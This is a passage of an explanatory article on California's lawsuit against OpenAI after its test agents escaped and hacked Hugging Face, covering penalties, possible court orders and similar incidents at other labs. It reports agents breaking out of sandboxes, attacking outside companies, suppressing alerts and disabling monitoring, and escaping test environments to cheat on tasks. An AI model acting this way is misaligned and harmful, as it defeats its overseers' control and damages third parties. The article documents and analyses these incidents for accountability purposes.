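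He also alleges that the July attack was part of a pattern. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were and how OpenAI counted them. The ExploitGym experiments that OpenAI started on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents in total, so 80 incidents might be a tiny fraction of all runs. But the public also cares about how much harm a failure can do, and one of these failures led to a break-in at another company.

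Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding the details that would settle the question. The company allegedly answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that it had engaged constructively with his office and published detailed technical and independent reports. Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand transcripts, but METR cannot fine anyone, and it agreed to a scope that excluded the company's own response. A prosecutor wants to know who ignored which alert, and a company risks much more by answering that.

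### What California wants from the court

The state is asking for civil penalties, restitution for people and organisations that lost money, and a court order to change OpenAI's practices. Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. It may be hard to identify any such profits, because OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the damage.

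The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

which OpenAI would hardly notice. Counting every misleading statement that reached a customer could produce a far larger sum. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, after the trial judge had counted misleading marketing messages about its pelvic implants individually. How the court counts could therefore matter more than how many incidents the state can prove.

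An order could do more than the fine. A judge might require OpenAI to monitor every test of a dangerous model, stop a test after an escape and report the escape to the state. OpenAI has already announced some of these measures, but an order would let the court punish the company if it abandoned them. To get an order, Bonta can point to events after July. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure suggests that the danger continues, though it cannot show what OpenAI should have foreseen in July.

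### "Every major AI lab"

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the lawsuit seems to single out OpenAI over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. There is good evidence that the problem is widespread. About a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that Anthropic's agents had also escaped test environments to cheat on tasks. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. On 6 August, Meta said one of its models had gone onto the internet on its own and hacked another company, according to an Associated Press story carried by SHOOTonline, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026).

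OpenAI is no less to blame because other companies also did wrong. The harm to Hugging Face is no smaller because Meta's model attacked somebody else. American courts rejected a similar defence in a 1932 case about tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Most tugs did not carry radios at the time, but the judges held the owners liable because an entire industry can be careless.

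OpenAI has a fair complaint about unequal treatment. If Meta's incident was as serious and resulted from as much carelessness, Meta should face the same questions. But a prosecutor has to choose a first case, and the July attack is unusually well documented, partly because of what OpenAI itself published. The better remedy for unequal treatment is to investigate the others. METR wants all developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and allow deeper investigations of the worst. If Anthropic and Meta knew of escapes before July and kept quiet, they also should have warned their competitors.

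The reply could even hurt OpenAI in court, because a company that describes uncontrolled agents as a challenge known across the industry will struggle to argue that nobody could have seen the attack coming. Meta's announcement came after the attack, so it shows how common the problem was, but not what OpenAI knew on 7 July. OpenAI's own alerts from May, June and early July are much stronger evidence of that. California courts generally do not accept later repairs as proof of earlier fault, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. Under that rule, OpenAI's new monitoring could not be used to prove fault, but its record of what staff had seen before the restart probably could.

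### When the trail leads nowhere

Investigators could trace this attack because the agents left plenty of evidence. The address of an OpenAI system turned up in Hugging Face's investigation, along with an outside account that OpenAI had already linked to its agents. The stolen credentials matched too. Even so, for at least four days Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, and it found out only because OpenAI checked and came forward. If someone had run the same agents on a downloaded open-weight model, there might have been no developer with records to compare.

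Courts will probably learn little from California v. OpenAI about cases where no single actor is in control, since OpenAI does not deny that the agents were its own. The case would be different if agents from several companies had found each other on a public website and planned an attack together. Each company's agents might have written a few of the messages, none of them decisive. The court would then need the rules about joint causes and unidentified wrongdoers, as well as records that one of the companies might not have kept.

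Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and the lawsuit can also address only part of that culture. A judge can order OpenAI to supervise its tests, but Google and Anthropic are not defendants, and their progress is one reason OpenAI is in a hurry. OpenAI expects criminals to copy what its agents did. If hospitals and small businesses are hacked more often over the next few years as a result, no victim will be able to prove how much of the increase came from OpenAI's July 2026 test.
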